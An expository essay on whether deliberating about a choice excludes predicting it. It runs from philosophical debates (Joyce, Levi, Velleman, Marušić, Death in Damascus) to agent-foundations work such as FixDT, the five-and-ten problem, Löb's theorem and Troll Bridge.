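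Another of his objections concerns people who don't know who they are. Suppose the clinic shows the smoker anonymous files on two patients who are deciding tonight whether to quit, and she knows that one file is hers but not which. Under the strong form, she may not forecast her own choice, and she has no basis for forecasting one patient's choice and not the other's, so she can forecast neither. Even if she is 99.9 per cent sure which file is hers, she must give up both forecasts to be certain of obeying the strong form.

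Liu and Price think such gaps are common and harmless. They imagine Miss Marple, who is 75 per cent confident before lunch that the butler did it. At lunch she finds new evidence, and she spends the afternoon working out what it means. A constable who reported that afternoon that she was 75 per cent confident would be misleading, because she is between credences, like a satnav recalculating a route. Real people take time to conditionalize, so they all have such gaps. If Marple knew in the morning that she would spend the afternoon this way, a literal reading of Reflection would leave her without a credence in the morning too.

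The comparison with Marple fits the smoker less well, because Marple has found new evidence and the smoker has only been thinking. Liu and Price acknowledge this difference and explain it by a feature of self-knowledge called transparency.

### Answering by deciding

Liu and Price take the idea from Richard Moran's *Authority and Estrangement* (2001). A person searches her memory to find out whether she believed yesterday that it would rain, but she looks out of the window to find out whether she believes it is raining now. The question about her present belief is "transparent", in that she answers it by answering a question about the weather. Moran thinks the same is true of present action. When people ask themselves what they are going to do now, they normally consider the reasons for each option and answer by deciding.

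Liu and Price describe a guest at a bed and breakfast who says every morning that he expects to order toast the next day, and then never orders it. After a week, the owner asks him whether he will have toast today, and then whether he expects to order it. The day before, he could predict whether he would order toast today, but now her second question just repeats her first. Liu and Price think this is because anyone who takes responsibility for a choice has to answer both questions by choosing, and not just because the guest may be unable to think about two things at once.

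Liu and Price also use this to answer Hájek's point that the smoker knows more about herself than onlookers do. On their view, deliberating gives her a way of knowing what she will do that nobody else has, but while she deliberates she cannot predict her choice from her record, as onlookers can. They allow her a credence about her choice if she has reached it by deliberating, even tentatively, and rule out only a credence based on the forty Sundays.

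Transparency describes well how people usually answer such questions, but the smoker may be able to answer in another way. If the doctor asks what she is going to do, she will answer by deciding. If the doctor then asks how likely she is to decide to quit tonight, she can understand the question and say "one in ten". Liu and Price would presumably say that she has stopped deliberating in order to answer. That may be right, but the thesis then depends on a narrow sense of "deliberating", and they agree that it fails if people use the terms more broadly.

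### Beliefs that supply their own evidence

In a 2002 reply to Levi, Joyce appears to hold the opposite view, writing that deliberation "mandates" prediction rather than crowding it out. He treats a decision as involving a kind of belief. As the smoker weighs her reasons, her confidence in "I decide to quit" rises when quitting looks better and falls when it looks worse, and once she is certain, she has decided. Forming most beliefs this way would be wishful thinking, but a belief about what one is deciding makes itself true, so in Joyce's view her growing confidence is evidence for itself.

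In 2007 Joyce named this result the evidential autonomy thesis: someone who takes herself to be free doesn't have to make her beliefs about what she will do fit the evidence she had before deliberating. The smoker may therefore become certain that she is deciding to quit, despite the thirty-six Sundays when she didn't.

Liu and Price argue that Joyce and Levi mostly disagree about words. Joyce and Levi both think that a smoker can form an intention to quit without deferring to her record. Joyce calls the half-formed intention a partial belief, and Levi and Ramsey do not. Joyce agrees that it is "always fallacious" to reason that one should do something because one is likely to do it. Liu and Price would go further than Joyce, who permits the smoker to ignore her record. They think that she has already set it aside in deliberating.

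The choice of words makes some practical difference. On Joyce's view, a half-persuaded smoker has a credence that she will quit, so she can also have a credence that she will need nicotine patches tomorrow. On Levi's view, she has neither credence. Fernandes points out that such predictions help people make further plans while they are still undecided.

Joyce's thesis also applies only where deciding on an act is enough to bring it about. Let D be the smoker's decision tonight to quit, and Q her still being off cigarettes in a year. By deciding, she raises P(D) from 0.1 to 1. But P(Q | D) is 0.2, so once she has decided, P(Q) is 0.2. Joyce says in a footnote that a person's freedom from the evidence does not extend to acts that will result from her later deliberations. Her decision makes the record of her Sundays irrelevant, but not the doctor's figure.

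### Knowing by intending

Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) suggests that a resolution differs in kind from the doctor's forecast. She imagines a man who goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the list and the detective's record both say "butter" but the man has bought margarine, the detective's mistake is in what he wrote, while the man's is in what he did. The detective knows what the man is doing by observing it, whereas the man knows it by intending to do it. Likewise, when the smoker says "I'm going to quit" and then smokes on Tuesday, we would say that she failed to do what she intended, rather than that she misjudged the evidence.

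The philosopher David Velleman accepts that intentions differ from ordinary forecasts but holds that they are still beliefs. As Fernandes explains his account, people want to know what they are doing, which gives them some motivation to do whatever they expect to do. If the smoker's motives are evenly balanced, believing that she will refuse the next cigarette, or that she will smoke it, can be enough to make it happen. Either belief would be a self-consistent forecast. Velleman calls this epistemic freedom, the freedom to "affirm any one of several incompatible propositions without risk of being wrong".

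He adapts an example of Anscombe's in which a doctor tells a patient, in front of a nurse, where the nurse will take him. The nurse will do as the doctor says, so the doctor can name any likely destination and be right, even with conclusive evidence of where the patient will end up.

Velleman requires the person to have evidence that her belief would make itself true. The smoker may have such evidence for the belief that she will refuse the next cigarette. But she has quit four times and it never lasted, which is evidence that believing she won't smoke in the coming year would not make it true.

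Fernandes objects that people can have this freedom over beliefs that have nothing to do with deciding. If the smoker's husband tells her that she will accept the next cigarette, and she believes him, her belief may help make itself true, even though she formed it by taking his word. Fernandes also argues, following several earlier critics, that a belief isn't justified in advance just because it would be justified once someone held it. For example, a boy whose mother buys whatever he expects from Santa still has no grounds for expecting one toy rather than another.

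In another of Fernandes's examples, a man is so stubborn that he would swim across a river full of crocodiles if he believed he would, but he is too frightened to believe it. A smoker who has relapsed four times might be in a similar position. Even if believing she would quit would lead her to succeed, she may be unable to believe it.

### Resolving against the evidence

Marušić (2015), in *Evidence and Agency*, describes a dilemma for a smoker who resolves to quit. If she believes that she will succeed, she believes against her evidence and seems irrational. If she believes that there is a good chance she will fail, she seems insincere.

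She might resolve only to try, but Marušić thinks the same problem returns. *Promising to Try* (2015) sets out his argument as it applies to promises. If trying requires resisting temptation, someone who promises to try is still promising against the evidence. If trying doesn't require that, her promise commits her to too little.

Marušić answers that when something is important enough to us, we can rationally believe that we will do it, even against the evidence. This differs from believing something because the belief is comforting or useful. Gava writes in *Marušić on the conditions for promising and deciding* that the belief concerns something we want to make true by acting. Marušić calls relying on the statistics instead "epistemic evasion", since the smoker would be predicting what she will do when she ought to be deciding.

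Vavova, in *Deliberation and prediction*, draws on this view to argue that Hájek has missed the most plausible version of the thesis. Ordering wine is easy, so it doesn't show what is at stake. She uses two cases from Marušić instead. In one, a runner who wants to enter a marathon has kept only 30 per cent of her past exercise resolutions. In the other, a runner always keeps her resolutions but has to win a place in a lottery, where her chance is also 30 per cent.

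A bookmaker should offer the same odds on both runners, even though the first can decide to keep training and the second can't decide to win the lottery. Vavova argues that if the first runner treats her 30 per cent chance like a lottery ticket, she treats something that is up to her as if it weren't, and may bring about her own failure. Vavova has the same worry about women in philosophy, who are more likely than men to leave the subject at each stage. A student who took the dropout rates as her own odds might give up at once.

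Vavova doesn't conclude that people should ignore such figures. A longtime smoker who forgets how hard it is to quit may try to do so without any support, or in the most stressful month of the year. She thinks deliberation "complicates" prediction, and she sketches two ways it might. The runner might be more confident of success than the 30 per cent warrants, on the grounds that statistics don't constrain free choices as they do lotteries. Or she might be less sure that 30 per cent is the right estimate. Vavova admits that the first proposal violates the principle that a credence should match the known chance.

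The runner's freedom is a poor reason for extra confidence, because she was just as free when she broke 70 per cent of her resolutions. A simpler explanation is that both runners should have a credence of 0.3, but only the one with the poor record can do much to change it. Suppose the smoker's chance of lasting a year would rise from 0.2 to 0.35 if she joined a support group. The lottery entrant has no comparable way to improve the odds. This doesn't fully answer Marušić, though, because even with the group the smoker should expect to fail, and he would still ask whether she can sincerely resolve to succeed.

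### Planning for a relapse

White denies that the smoker has to believe she will succeed. He imagines a man outside a police station who has committed a serious crime. The man knows that if he goes in to confess, he will probably turn round and leave without a word. It may still be right for him to go in, because confessing matters so much.

The same reasoning can favour quitting. Suppose lasting the year is worth 100 to the smoker, a failed attempt is worth −10, and attending the support group subtracts a further 5. Not trying is worth 0.

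- Quitting alone: 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 10 = 12
- Quitting with the group: 0.35 × 100 − 0.65 × 10 − 5 = 23.5

The smoker should try to quit, and she should join the group, even though she will probably fail with or without it. She can reach this conclusion only by using the doctor's figure.

White also rejects the charge of evasion. A man who knows that he tends to be cruel to his mother on the phone sends her an email on Mother's Day instead. He doesn't deny that his cruelty would be his own doing, but he doubts that he would keep a resolution made now during the call. The smoker can stay away from a party on Friday for the same reason.

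But White thinks expected value alone permits too much. A dieter who has never kept to a diet reasons that he will soon abandon this one, so he may as well have the pizza. The smoker could likewise tell herself that she will be smoking again by spring, so one cigarette tonight will do no harm. White thinks this prediction gives her no new reason to smoke, and that she is only using it to dismiss her reasons not to. In his view, she may use predictions to limit the damage her weakness does, but not as an excuse to enjoy what she would give up if she were stronger.

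If a smoker is going to relapse anyway, she may well be right that one more cigarette makes little difference to her health. But this excuse is part of why she is likely to relapse, because if she finds it convincing tonight, she will probably find it convincing tomorrow.

### Proving the forecaster wrong

A smoker might also quit because her doctor said that she wouldn't. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019), a blog post, describes a machine that predicts what people will do next with 99 per cent accuracy, as long as they don't see its predictions. Bob, a rebel, is then shown its prediction about him. He does something only if the machine gives a probability below 50 per cent that he will do it. Someone who enjoys defying predictions has a reason to take them into account, so the post uses Bob to question Joyce's claim that reasoning from the probability of one's own act is always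 fallacious.

Liu and Price suggest a way to defend Joyce. They consider someone who does something because she predicted that she would and wants to prove herself right. Her reason is the past fact that she made the prediction, not the credence itself. Similarly, the smoker can use the fact that her doctor made a forecast and it annoyed her.

This defence is harder to apply if the rebel is also the forecaster. Suppose the smoker reacts to her own current credence as Bob reacts to the machine. If her credence that she will quit is one-half or more, she won't quit, and if it is less, she will. Any credence she settles on leads her to act against it, so she has no self-consistent forecast.

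## Death in Damascus

The contrarian smoker's credence about her own act changed what she wanted to do. In a case the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper published in 1978, a man's wants stay the same, but his credence about where he will go changes where he thinks it is safe to go.

A traveller must spend tomorrow in Aleppo or Damascus. Death's appointment book already names one of the two cities. The traveller dies if he goes to that city and escapes if he goes to the other. Death chose the city by predicting where the traveller would go, and the traveller believes that such predictions are right 90 per cent of the time, whichever city a person goes to. Escaping is worth 1 to him and dying 0.

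Suppose he is leaning towards Aleppo and has an act probability of 0.8 for going there. Death will be in Aleppo if he goes there and Death foresaw it, or if he goes to Damascus and Death got it wrong:

P(Death in Aleppo) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

Nothing he does now can alter the book, so Aleppo seems to offer him a 0.26 chance of escape and Damascus a 0.74 chance, and he starts to favour Damascus. But if he becomes sure that he will go to Damascus, he must put the probability that Death is there at 0.9, and then Aleppo looks safer, just as Damascus would if he were sure of going to Aleppo.

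### Do the two decision theories need act probabilities?

Evidential decision theorists rank acts by conditional forecasts. The traveller's chance of escape is 0.1 given that he goes to Aleppo and 0.1 given that he goes to Damascus, so the two cities tie. His 0.8 probability of going to Aleppo doesn't affect the ranking. Causal decision theorists think he should consider only what his going would bring about, so they use interventional forecasts. P(escape | do(Aleppo)) is the probability that Death is in Damascus, which is 0.26 when the traveller's probability of going to Aleppo is 0.8 and changes with that probability.

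The two theories disagree more sharply if one journey is harder. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, discusses a version in which one option is worse by a tenth of the value of escaping. If avoiding the harder road to Aleppo is worth 0.1 to the traveller, an evidential theorist values Aleppo at 0 and Damascus at 0.1, and so recommends Damascus. A causal theorist still finds that choosing either city makes the other look better.

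Evidential theorists can do without act probabilities if they take conditional probabilities as basic. Causal theorists can do without act probabilities in some cases. In Newcomb's problem, a chooser can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if she predicted that he would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted that he would take both. Whatever is in the closed box, he gets $1,000 more by taking both, so a causal theorist can recommend taking both without assigning a probability to the prediction. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, notes that causal theorists often talk as if information about one's own likely acts were always irrelevant, when it is irrelevant only in cases like this one.

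Which city is better for the traveller depends on what the book says, so a causal theorist needs a probability that Death is in Aleppo. Together with the 90 per cent accuracy, that probability fixes the traveller's act probability, just as the diner's credence about the cheese fixed hers. Hájek concludes that in such cases, someone without act probabilities cannot work out causal expected utilities.

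Levi starts from the same arithmetic and reaches the opposite conclusion. He argues that causal decision theory and its rivals disagree about Newcomb's problem only if the predictor's predictions have unconditional probabilities, which imply probabilities for the chooser's own acts. Levi thinks a person who is deliberating should not have such probabilities, so he denies that these puzzles are proper decision problems. He accepts only theories that rank options by the probabilities of consequences given each act. On such a theory, the traveller has a 0.1 chance of survival in either city. He never wavers, because he assigns no probability to his own choice (the 0.8) and so none to Death's location (the 0.74). This view is consistent, but it means that the traveller can have no opinion about where Death is, although a porter watching him pack for Aleppo can.

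### Do act probabilities do any work?

Besides his betting argument, Spohn had a simpler one for the strong form of the crowding-out thesis. To decide, a person has to consider what each act would lead to and how much he would like the result. In a passage that Rabinowicz quotes, Spohn says the person then "chooses the act he likes most – be its probability as it may". Nobody could infer the act's probability from the person's choices or preferences, and Spohn thinks a decision model should contain only what can be inferred from them.

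Rabinowicz answers that even useless act probabilities need not be discarded unless they do harm. He also thinks they can be useful. Someone with little time can skip an option that looks unattractive and that he is unlikely to choose. The traveller's changing act probabilities also help to explain why he can't make up his mind, since each change alters his estimate of where Death is, which changes his inclination again.

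Spohn replied privately that the last two answers treat decision theory as a theory of how deliberation proceeds, which he considered an entirely different subject that had no adequate theory. This is a fair response to the point about saving time, since the low probability affects only what the person thinks about, not how he ranks it. It is less convincing about the traveller, because on the causal theory his probability of 0.8 affects how the cities compare at a single moment, before any deliberation has begun. So Spohn's claim that act probabilities play no role holds only if the traveller should rank the cities in some other way.

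Hájek adds that a credence can exist without affecting any decision. He draws a comparison, borrowed from Edward Elliott, with the statistician Leonard Savage's decision theory. In that theory, how much a person values events outside her control doesn't affect what she should choose, but she can still prefer that one of them happen. Hájek thinks credences mainly represent uncertainty, and the traveller is uncertain where he will go.

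### Deliberation as a series of revisions

In *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation* (1990), the philosopher Brian Skyrms models deliberation as a process in which a person repeatedly revises the probabilities of her own acts. She starts out undecided, with some probability for each option. She calculates the options' expected utilities and averages them, weighted by her act probabilities, to get the value of her present state of indecision. She then raises the probability of any option better than this average and lowers the probability of any worse. Her new act probabilities may be evidence about the world, so she recalculates the expected utilities and continues until nothing changes.

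Joyce gives one rule for these revisions:

new P(act) = old P(act) × expected utility of the act / average expected utility

At the start, the traveller's average is 0.8 × 0.26 + 0.2 × 0.74 = 0.356. His new probability for Aleppo is therefore 0.8 × 0.26 / 0.356, or about 0.58. If he keeps applying the rule, he gets these figures:

| Revisions made | P(goes to Aleppo) | P(Death in Aleppo) | Value of Aleppo | Value of Damascus |
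|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Each revision moves him only part of the way, so he approaches 0.5 instead of swinging from one city to the other forever. If the road to Aleppo lowers the value of going there by 0.1, the process stops when his probability of going there is about 0.44. The rule works only for someone who obeys the weak form of the crowding-out thesis. A traveller who began with probability 1 for Aleppo would stay at 1, even though by his own figures Damascus would be worth 0.9, because the rule multiplies his probability for Damascus, which is zero.

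Frank Arntzenius built a decision theory on this model in 2008. As Hájek describes it, a decision may be "mixed", meaning that the person finishes deliberating with some probability for each of several acts. The model can use either kind of expected utility, and Arntzenius prefers the causal kind. Deliberation on this view is compatible with act probabilities and consists largely of revising them.

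A mixed decision differs from a coin toss. If the traveller tossed a fair coin whose result Death could not foresee, he would have an even chance of escape. If he instead ends his deliberation with a credence of 0.5 that he will go to each city, Death's prediction is still right nine times in ten, so his credence that he will survive is only 0.1. He still values each city at 0.5, because that would be his chance of survival if something outside him sent him there.

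Evidential theorists have used revised act probabilities too. Ellery Eells argued that someone facing Newcomb's problem who knows her own beliefs and desires learns nothing more about the prediction from her act, so she can take both boxes, as a causal theorist would. Simon Huttegger later combined this idea with Skyrms's model. Khan finds that Huttegger's version makes the evidential and causal theories agree in Newcomb's problem. In the version of Death in Damascus with a costly journey, she finds that the result depends on exactly how the act stops being evidence as the person deliberates.

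### When to act on a ranking

Gibbard and Harper thought that instability was the right verdict on the traveller's case, because he would have reason to regret either choice. Joyce thinks causal decision theory has more to offer. He distinguishes ranking acts from acting on the ranking. At 0.8 the traveller should rank Damascus higher, but he shouldn't leave yet, because he hasn't considered what his new preference tells him about where he will go and therefore about where Death is. His ranking also favours Damascus only while he thinks he is unlikely to go there.

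At 0.5 neither problem remains. In Joyce's view, the traveller may then simply pick either city, since he sees no advantage in one over the other. He will regret his choice as soon as he makes it, but Joyce sees nothing wrong with this when every option has the same drawback. This will disappoint someone who wants to be told which city to go to. Joyce replies that we should not expect more, since decision theory is fundamentally about the state of mind from which a person chooses.

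According to Joyce, act probabilities also change their meaning. During deliberation they are predictions, based on the assumption that a person will probably do what he is increasingly motivated to do. When deliberation ends, they measure the strength of his motives. The traveller may then believe that people with his motives go to Aleppo half the time, without believing that he himself has a 0.5 probability of going.

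A person can treat her act probability as something she has learned about herself or as something she is choosing, and the difference can matter a great deal. Joyce shows this with an example from the philosopher Andy Egan, in which a woman is deciding whether to shoot a tyrant. Thirty per cent of people in her position have a brain lesion. Of those with the lesion, 70 per cent shoot, but they miss. Of those without it, 10 per cent shoot, and they always hit. Hitting is worth 10 to her, missing −10 and not shooting 0, so she is indifferent between shooting and not shooting when her credence that she has the lesion is 0.5.

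If she treats her growing inclination to shoot as a discovery about herself, she keeps fixed the proportion of shooters who have the lesion, which is 0.75, and the proportion of non-shooters who have it, which is 0.125. She then finishes with a 0.6 probability of shooting:

0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.5

If she treats the inclination as her own doing, but within limits set by the lesion, she keeps fixed how often people with and without it shoot. She then finishes at 0.4:

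0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.4

Joyce connects the first method with the view that free choices are unconstrained by earlier causes, and the second with the view that an act can be free and still be partly an effect of something like the lesion. He leans towards the second but says he has no principled argument against the first. Whether the agent deciding whether to shoot ends up leaning towards or against it therefore depends on how she regards the probability of her own act. The traveller ends with a probability of 0.5 for each city on either method, because the two cities are symmetrical.

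### Evidence, reasons and intentions

In his 2002 reply to Levi, which Liu and Price quote, Joyce called act probabilities "a kind of epiphenomena in decision theory". Unlike Levi, he thought people needed them, because a person's growing confidence that she will decide on an act helps cause the act. Act probabilities therefore help explain what she does, though in his view they never justify it. He saw no danger of bad reasoning as long as act probabilities did not enter into any act's expected utility.

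The traveller uses his 0.8 in valuing both cities, but this doesn't break the condition, because his reason for avoiding Aleppo is that Death is probably there, not that he himself is likely to go. His inclination to go is evidence of where Death is, much as a low barometer reading is evidence of the storm that gives someone a reason to stay in. By 2009 Joyce explicitly held that a person should use information about what she is likely to do whenever it bears on what her acts would cause. Act probabilities can therefore affect which act is justified without being reasons for it.

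Liu and Price think the crowding-out thesis can survive Skyrms's model. They distinguish the whole process from its individual steps. At each step, the traveller first revises a half-formed intention and only then has a credence based on it. This may be right about each step, but the process also requires him to look at his latest intention and infer what Death probably predicted, as the porter might. He alternates between deciding and forecasting his own choice, which Rabinowicz's milder reading of the thesis allows.

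### Choosing a belief that will be true

In *FixDT* (2023), the AI researcher Abram Demski describes "fixed-point decision theory", under which the traveller would not need to alternate. The theory draws on ideas from Scott Garrabrant and several others. Demski starts with the railway platform in the Harry Potter books, which people can reach only if they believe they can walk through a wall. Someone with a fixed credence about the wall would be stuck with it, whether or not it helped her. Demski's agent instead begins with a function that takes any set of probabilities the agent might adopt and gives the probabilities that would be correct if the agent adopted that set.

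The agent may then settle only on a self-consistent belief, meaning one that the function returns unchanged. If there are several, it picks the one with the highest expected utility. "I will get through" and "I will not get through" are both self-consistent, so a person who wants to catch the train believes that she will get through, and does. Velleman's epistemic freedom allows her either belief, and Demski adds a rule for choosing between them.

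The contrarian smoker had no self-consistent forecast because her response jumped when her credence reached one-half. Demski avoids such cases by requiring the function to be continuous, which guarantees at least one self-consistent belief. If the smoker's probability of quitting fell smoothly from 1 to 0 as her credence rose from 0.49 to 0.51, a credence of 0.5 would be self-consistent.

Demski then suggests connecting actions directly to beliefs. A robot's motor might run whenever the robot is confident enough that the motor will run. The robot would not need a list of possible actions, because its actions would be whatever parts of the world responded to its probabilities.

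Suppose the traveller works like this and automatically goes wherever he is certain he is going. He can be certain of going to Aleppo or certain of going to Damascus, and in each case 90 per cent confident that Death is in that city. Both beliefs are self-consistent, and each gives him a 0.1 chance of escape. If taking the road to Aleppo lowers his payoff by 0.1, the belief that he is going to Damascus is better, so he adopts it and goes there. He agrees with the evidential theorist and doesn't waver, because he compares whole beliefs, each with its own estimate of where Death is. He never considers how he would do if he believed he was going to Damascus but went to Aleppo, the comparison that makes the causal theorist's traveller keep changing his mind.

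In most decision theories, a person has credences, uses them to compare acts, and then acts. Here the traveller does all this at once. When he becomes certain that he will go to Damascus, he makes both a correct forecast and a choice, because he adopts the belief for the value of the trip it will cause.

A critic could say that this is just an ordinary choice. Self-consistency permits either city, and only the traveller's preferences favour Damascus. Liu and Price would presumably call what he adopts an intention. Fernandes's point about the boy and Santa also applies, since before the traveller adopts the belief he has no more evidence for it than for its rival. Spohn and Levi could even cite the model in support of their view. Until the traveller settles on a belief, he has no act probability, only a function that gives what would follow from each belief he might adopt. He acquires an act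 probability by choosing, which is when the strong form allows him to have one.

Demski's own main objection is that the agent may be unable to learn what it controls. It sees only what happens under the belief it adopts. If a robot always believes that its motor will stay off, the motor stays off and the robot is always right. It never gets evidence against the false hypothesis that the motor cannot run.

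Whether a robot can learn this depends on how the motor responds to beliefs near the self-consistent ones. A reader's review published with *FixDT* gives two example formulas. With the first, a credence of 0.6 that the motor will run makes it run with probability 0.79, and a credence of 0.79 makes it run with probability 0.92. The robot keeps finding that it should have been more confident, so it can learn to be certain. With the second, a credence of 0.6 makes the motor run with probability 0.504, and the robot drifts back towards 0.5, even though certainty is also self-consistent. The reviewer would be content to let the agent choose only among learnable beliefs. Demski worries that these may be terrible and the unlearnable ones wonderful.

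As one remedy, Demski considers building motors that shift the robot's probabilities towards better outcomes and then respond to the shifted probabilities. A stronger shift lets the robot learn to bring about more good outcomes. But at the limit, the motor selects the best act given the robot's beliefs. This is ordinary decision theory again, with one part of the machine forecasting and another choosing.

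## A program that can prove what it will do

The agent in *FixDT* picks the best of several beliefs that would each make themselves true. A program that reasons by logical proof can end up with a self-fulfilling belief, possibly a bad one, without comparing it to any other. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) illustrate this in *Embedded Agency* with the five-and-ten problem, in which a program can take a $5 note or a $10 note, and more money is better. The program has its own full source code and that of its surroundings.

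A video game player is outside the game and can ask what each button would do. An embedded agent, in Demski and Garrabrant's sense, is part of the world it reasons about. Its own action is a fact about that world, which it may be able to work out in advance. If it can, it is unclear what "if I took the other note" means.

In the five-and-ten problem, the world is a short program that pays out whatever the agent takes. The agent program works like this:

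1. Spend a long but limited time searching for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take the 5, I get x, and if I take the 10, I get y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10.
2. If the search finds a proof in which x is greater than y, take the 5.
3. Otherwise, take the 10.

Demski and Garrabrant show that if the search is long enough, the program always takes the 5, even though the 10 pays more.

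### The spurious proof

In logic, "if A then B" is true whenever A is false, whatever B is. So if the program takes the 5 instead of the 10, "if it takes the 10, it gets nothing" and "if it takes the 10, it gets a million" are both true. Let P be the sentence "if I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0".

1. Suppose there is a proof of P.
2. A long enough search finds it. Since 5 is greater than 0, the program takes the 5.
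3. The world pays 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The program does not take the 10, so the second half of P is true because its condition is false.
5. Therefore, if P is provable, P is true.

Showing that P is provable also requires Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to formal systems such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. If such a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P. The five steps above use only the source code of the program and the world, so the system can carry them out and therefore prove P. The program finds a proof and takes the 5. Demski and Garrabrant call such a proof spurious.

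Löb's theorem concerns what a system can prove about itself, as Levine (2026) stresses in *Math for AI safety*. Mathematicians looking at arithmetic from outside believe that whatever it proves is true. Arithmetic itself can prove "if this sentence is provable, then it is true" only for sentences it can already prove.

The proof of the theorem uses a sentence S that refers to itself: "if S is provable, then P". Suppose S is provable. The system can check that proof, so it can prove that S is provable. Combining this with S gives a proof of P. We assume the system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", so P is true. This shows that if S is provable, then P, which is S itself. The system can carry out this argument, so it has proved S, and P follows.

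Everything the five-and-ten program proves is true, but it mistakenly uses "if I take the 10, I get 0" as a guide to what taking the 10 would cause.

### Does the search have to be rigged?

*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, a forum post, objects that a program like this isn't looking for the best action, because its author has hard-coded it to look for one arbitrary statement. It also suggests that the problem may confuse what is provable with what a particular search will find. Demski and Garrabrant admit that they "slightly cheated", since their program takes the 5 when it finds a proof and the 10 by default. A program that tried short proofs first and took whichever note they supported would find the genuine proofs and take the 10.

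*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) gives a version of the argument in which two steps go from "a proof exists" to "the program will find that proof". The program needs some information about its search order to take these steps. If it could always take them, it could use the same reasoning to prove that it takes the 10, and arithmetic would be inconsistent.

Trying short proofs first does not reliably protect against spurious proofs, because the genuine proof may be longer. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (Slepnev, 2012) describes a world that runs a long, complicated computation before paying out the 10. The spurious proof concerns a case that never arises, so it can skip the computation that the genuine proof has to work through.

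Slepnev's main example splits the program in two. One part supplies a proof, and the other checks that the proof is valid and takes whatever action it shows to be best. Slepnev writes a supplier that searches for a proof that the worse action is best, and by Löb's theorem it finds one. The supplier has passed on only a valid proof of a true statement, yet it has determined the choice. So a predictor restricted to true statements can still steer whoever relies on it, if there are several true statements it could supply. A supplier that selected proofs for their effect on the choice would be an agent in the sense used in work on AI, but one that returned the shortest proof would not be, though the program might end up with the same $5.

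### When a self-fulfilling proof helps

Löb's theorem can also lead programs to a good result. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) uses a version in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing.

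Levine describes a program called FairBot, which reads its opponent's source code and cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, although they might seem likely to wait for each other forever. If the statement "both FairBots cooperate" is provable, each program finds the proof and cooperates, so the statement is true. By Löb's theorem, it follows that the statement is provable. The same argument does not work for "both FairBots defect", because a FairBot defects only when its search for a proof fails. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a special case of Löb's, a consistent system cannot prove that an unlimited search for a proof will fail.

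Real programs have to stop searching at some point. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of the theorem for limited searches. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) checks the reasoning about such programs by computer, using the proof language Lean.

A short post called *On decision-prediction fixed points* generalises from cases like these. If an agent models itself well enough, predicting its next action amounts to deciding on it. And whenever the agent believes that believing a statement would make it true, Löb's theorem implies that it will eventually believe the statement. The agent has less freedom than Velleman's smoker, who could adopt either of two incompatible beliefs about her next cigarette and be right. A consistent proof system can't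 meet Löb's condition for two incompatible statements, because it would then prove both. Which one it proves depends on the program's code, including its search order, not on which would be better.

### Playing chicken with the universe

Vladimir Nesov proposed a fix for the five-and-ten program, and *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (Slepnev, 2011) proved that it works. Before evaluating consequences, the program checks whether it can prove that it will not take some action. If it finds such a proof, it takes that action immediately. This is called the chicken rule, or playing chicken with the universe.

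Suppose the program could prove that if it takes the 10, it gets 0. From the world's code, it can also prove that if it takes the 10, it gets 10. It can't get both amounts, so it could prove that it won't take the 10. Under the rule it would then take the 10, and the system would have proved something false. If the system proves only truths, this never happens, so the program never acts on the rule and can prove only the real payoffs for the two notes.

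Slepnev gives the program a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can determine whether any given statement is provable. Benson-Tilsen shows that, for a class of simple programs that have such an oracle and know their own search order, the only way to guarantee the best result is to play chicken or search in an order that has the same effect.

Soares and Fallenstein describe a search of this kind, which tries the highest payoff first and takes the first action that provably leads to it. If the program could prove that it wouldn't take the 5, it could also prove that taking the 5 leads to the highest payoff, and it might take the 5 for that reason. But the method can fail when the program applies it to a different program. Suppose it has to find the best action for a program that can get 3, 2 or 1 and always picks the 1. Because the other program never picks the action that pays 2, it is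 vacuously true that if it picks that action, it gets 3, so the method may recommend that action.

Benson-Tilsen dislikes the chicken rule because a program that follows it deliberately undermines its own self-knowledge. He also doesn't know whether a program that could rewrite its own code would keep the rule. *Threatening to do the impossible* (2023) offers an alternative that guarantees that any proof that the program won't take an action is longer than the proof of what the action leads to, so it doesn't rely on threats of self-contradiction alone. A program that checks shorter proofs first will then find what the action leads to before it can use a false condition to prove a spurious consequence.

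In *Troll Bridge*, Demski describes a more serious problem and credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. A program can cross a bridge, which is worth 10, or wade through a stream, which is worth 0. It treats whatever it can prove as certain, and it follows a chicken rule for probabilities, which makes it cross if its probability of crossing is zero. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected utility. If the program crosses because of the chicken rule, a troll blows up the bridge, an outcome worth −10. If the system is consistent, the rule never applies and the bridge is safe.

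Suppose the program can prove that crossing leads to an explosion. If it crosses anyway, the chicken rule must be the reason, since crossing didn't look better, and the troll blows up the bridge. So if the statement "crossing leads to an explosion" is provable, it is true, and by Löb's theorem it is provable. The program therefore never crosses. It would stay put even if the explosion meant losing only a millionth of a unit, because it treats the explosion as a certainty rather than a risk.

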